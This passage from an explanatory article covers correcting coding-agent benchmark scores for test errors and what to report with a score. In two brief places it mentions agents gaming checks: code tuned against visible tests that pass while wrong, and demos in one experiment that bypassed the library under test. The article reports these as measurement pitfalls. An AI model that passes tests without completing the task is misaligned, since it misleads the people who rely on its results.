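| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

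The score hardly changes because the 86 false accepts and 57 false rejects nearly cancel. With the same error rates, however, a score of 30% would drop to 14%, and a score of 80% would rise to 86%.

The formula uses the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, here 20%, which is easy to confuse with the share of accepted programs that are wrong. In the table, 86 of the 600 accepted programs are wrong, or 14%. If an audit had found that 20% of accepted programs were wrong, 480 of the 600 would be correct. Since the tests reject a tenth of correct programs, there would be 480 / 0.9 = 533 correct programs in all, or 53%.

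Most of the audits of accepted patches report the share of accepted code that is wrong. That share depends heavily on the agent, even when the tests are the same. With the error rates above, 57% of the accepted programs would be wrong for the agent that scores 30%, and 4% for the agent that scores 80%. The share found in an audit of one agent is therefore not a reliable estimate for another.

The formula needs several assumptions:

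- Each program gets one verdict, pass or fail. The formula doesn't apply to the share of tests passed.
- The error rates come from similar programs, tasks and working conditions. An agent that revises its code against visible tests may have a much higher false-accept rate. If that rate were 40%, a score of 62% would correspond to only 44% correct.
- The two rates add up to less than 1. Otherwise, passing would be no evidence of correctness.
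- The score lies between a and 1 − r. In the example, a score of 95% would give an impossible 107%, which would show that at least one rate was wrong for that agent (or that the agent was lucky).

False-reject rates are particularly hard to transfer because they vary widely between tasks. OpenAI points out that developers often write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, rather than to accept every valid solution.

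The correction also makes the result less certain. With 200 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points for a score of 60% and about 10 points for the corrected figure, not counting errors in a and r. METR's division by 0.68 is the same formula with a = 0 and r = 0.32. It assumes that maintainers never approve a patch they should reject, and that all 47 human patches deserved approval.

### What to publish with a score

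Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues published a checklist for agent benchmarks in 2025. It asks whether a task can be solved only by an agent with the intended ability, whether a passing verdict means that the agent really completed the task, and whether the benchmark's authors disclose what readers need to interpret the results. For a library benchmark, a report that follows it would include:

- the ability that the score is meant to measure, and the parts of it that the tests leave out, such as readable code or speed;
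- the whole agent, including the model, its tools and instructions, the limits on time and money, and the number of attempts;
- what the agent could see or run, including tests, the original program and the internet;
- where the tests came from, and an estimate of both error rates with the method behind it;
- the number of tasks and a confidence interval;
- any check for memorised source code, and whether the software is older than the model;
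- the score of an agent that does nothing, and of a person if anyone has tried the tasks.

The report should also state whether anyone checked that the tests call the delivered library, since some demos in Ma and colleagues' experiment bypassed the library.

A short report on the imaginary agent above could read: "With $50 per task, one attempt and no access to the tests, the agent passed every test on 120 of 200 programs (60%, with a 95% interval from 53% to 67%). In our audit, the tests accepted 20% of wrong programs and rejected 10% of correct ones, so we estimate that 57% of the agent's programs are correct. All 200 originals were public before the model's training. Nobody has reviewed the code for quality."
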